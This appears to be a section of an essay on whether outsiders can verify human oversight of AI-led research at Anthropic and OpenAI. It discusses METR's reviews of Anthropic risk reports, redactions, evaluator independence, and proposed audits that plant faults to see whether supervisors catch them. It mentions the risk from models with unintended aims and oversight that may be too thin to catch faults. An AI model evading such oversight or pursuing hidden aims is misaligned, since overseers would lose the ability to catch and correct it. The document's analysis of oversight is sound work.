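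The leading AI companies publish more about how much work AI does than about how well people understand that work. Bodkin and colleagues report Anthropic's figure that Claude "led" 26% of the company's R&D work in August 2026. Claude led a task if it did most of the work from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved it. The person could do all of this without understanding the result.

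OpenAI publishes how often people have to intervene in agents' tasks. An intervention shows that somebody noticed something, but a researcher might step in because a program crashed, without having read any of it. The rate could also fall either because agents need less help or because people have stopped looking. Neither company has proposed a level at which its figures would trigger limits on AI work. Both are certified under an international standard for managing AI, but the standard covers management processes and doesn't test what staff understand.

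Some staff have described losing track of their work, including an Anthropic employee who spoke of days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Such an account gives an assessor a good reason to ask that person's colleagues to explain their own work, though one person's bad days don't show that a company has lost oversight.

METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports to check whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions. The February 2026 report concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed but found the report's evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had considered only that evidence. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

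*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from models with unintended aims was low. The reviewers based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on the company's safeguards. Risk can be low for that reason even when oversight is poor, and the reassurance will fade as the models improve. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not test whether the company's supervisors would catch a fault.

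In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

### What outsiders can establish

METR had much closer access for a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. That is roughly 1,100 hours, slightly more than the auditors would need for the comprehension audit pilot, so a company that can accommodate such a study could probably accommodate the pilot.

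METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe roughly what was missing, but readers can't check its reasoning.

Omissions can also change the impression a report gives. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

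Redactions don't always matter this much. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it removed nothing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where it says so. But an evaluator can vouch only for the evidence it has seen. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, found Anthropic's many admissions moderately encouraging, assuming the company was not leaving out the worst.

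Testing that assumption requires outsiders who can choose which work to examine, question the people responsible for it and plant faults in it without warning. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, although Bodkin and colleagues note that neither promise includes testing what staff understand. If a company refuses such tests, an assessor can't conclude that its oversight is lost, but has no good reason to assume it is merely thin.

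Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company to do this job. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic, but acknowledges that AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It has still been willing to publish criticisms of Anthropic. Gyges's objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can take back whatever powers it gives METR. If METR found that nobody at Anthropic could explain an important system, it could report this but could not make the company stop using the system.
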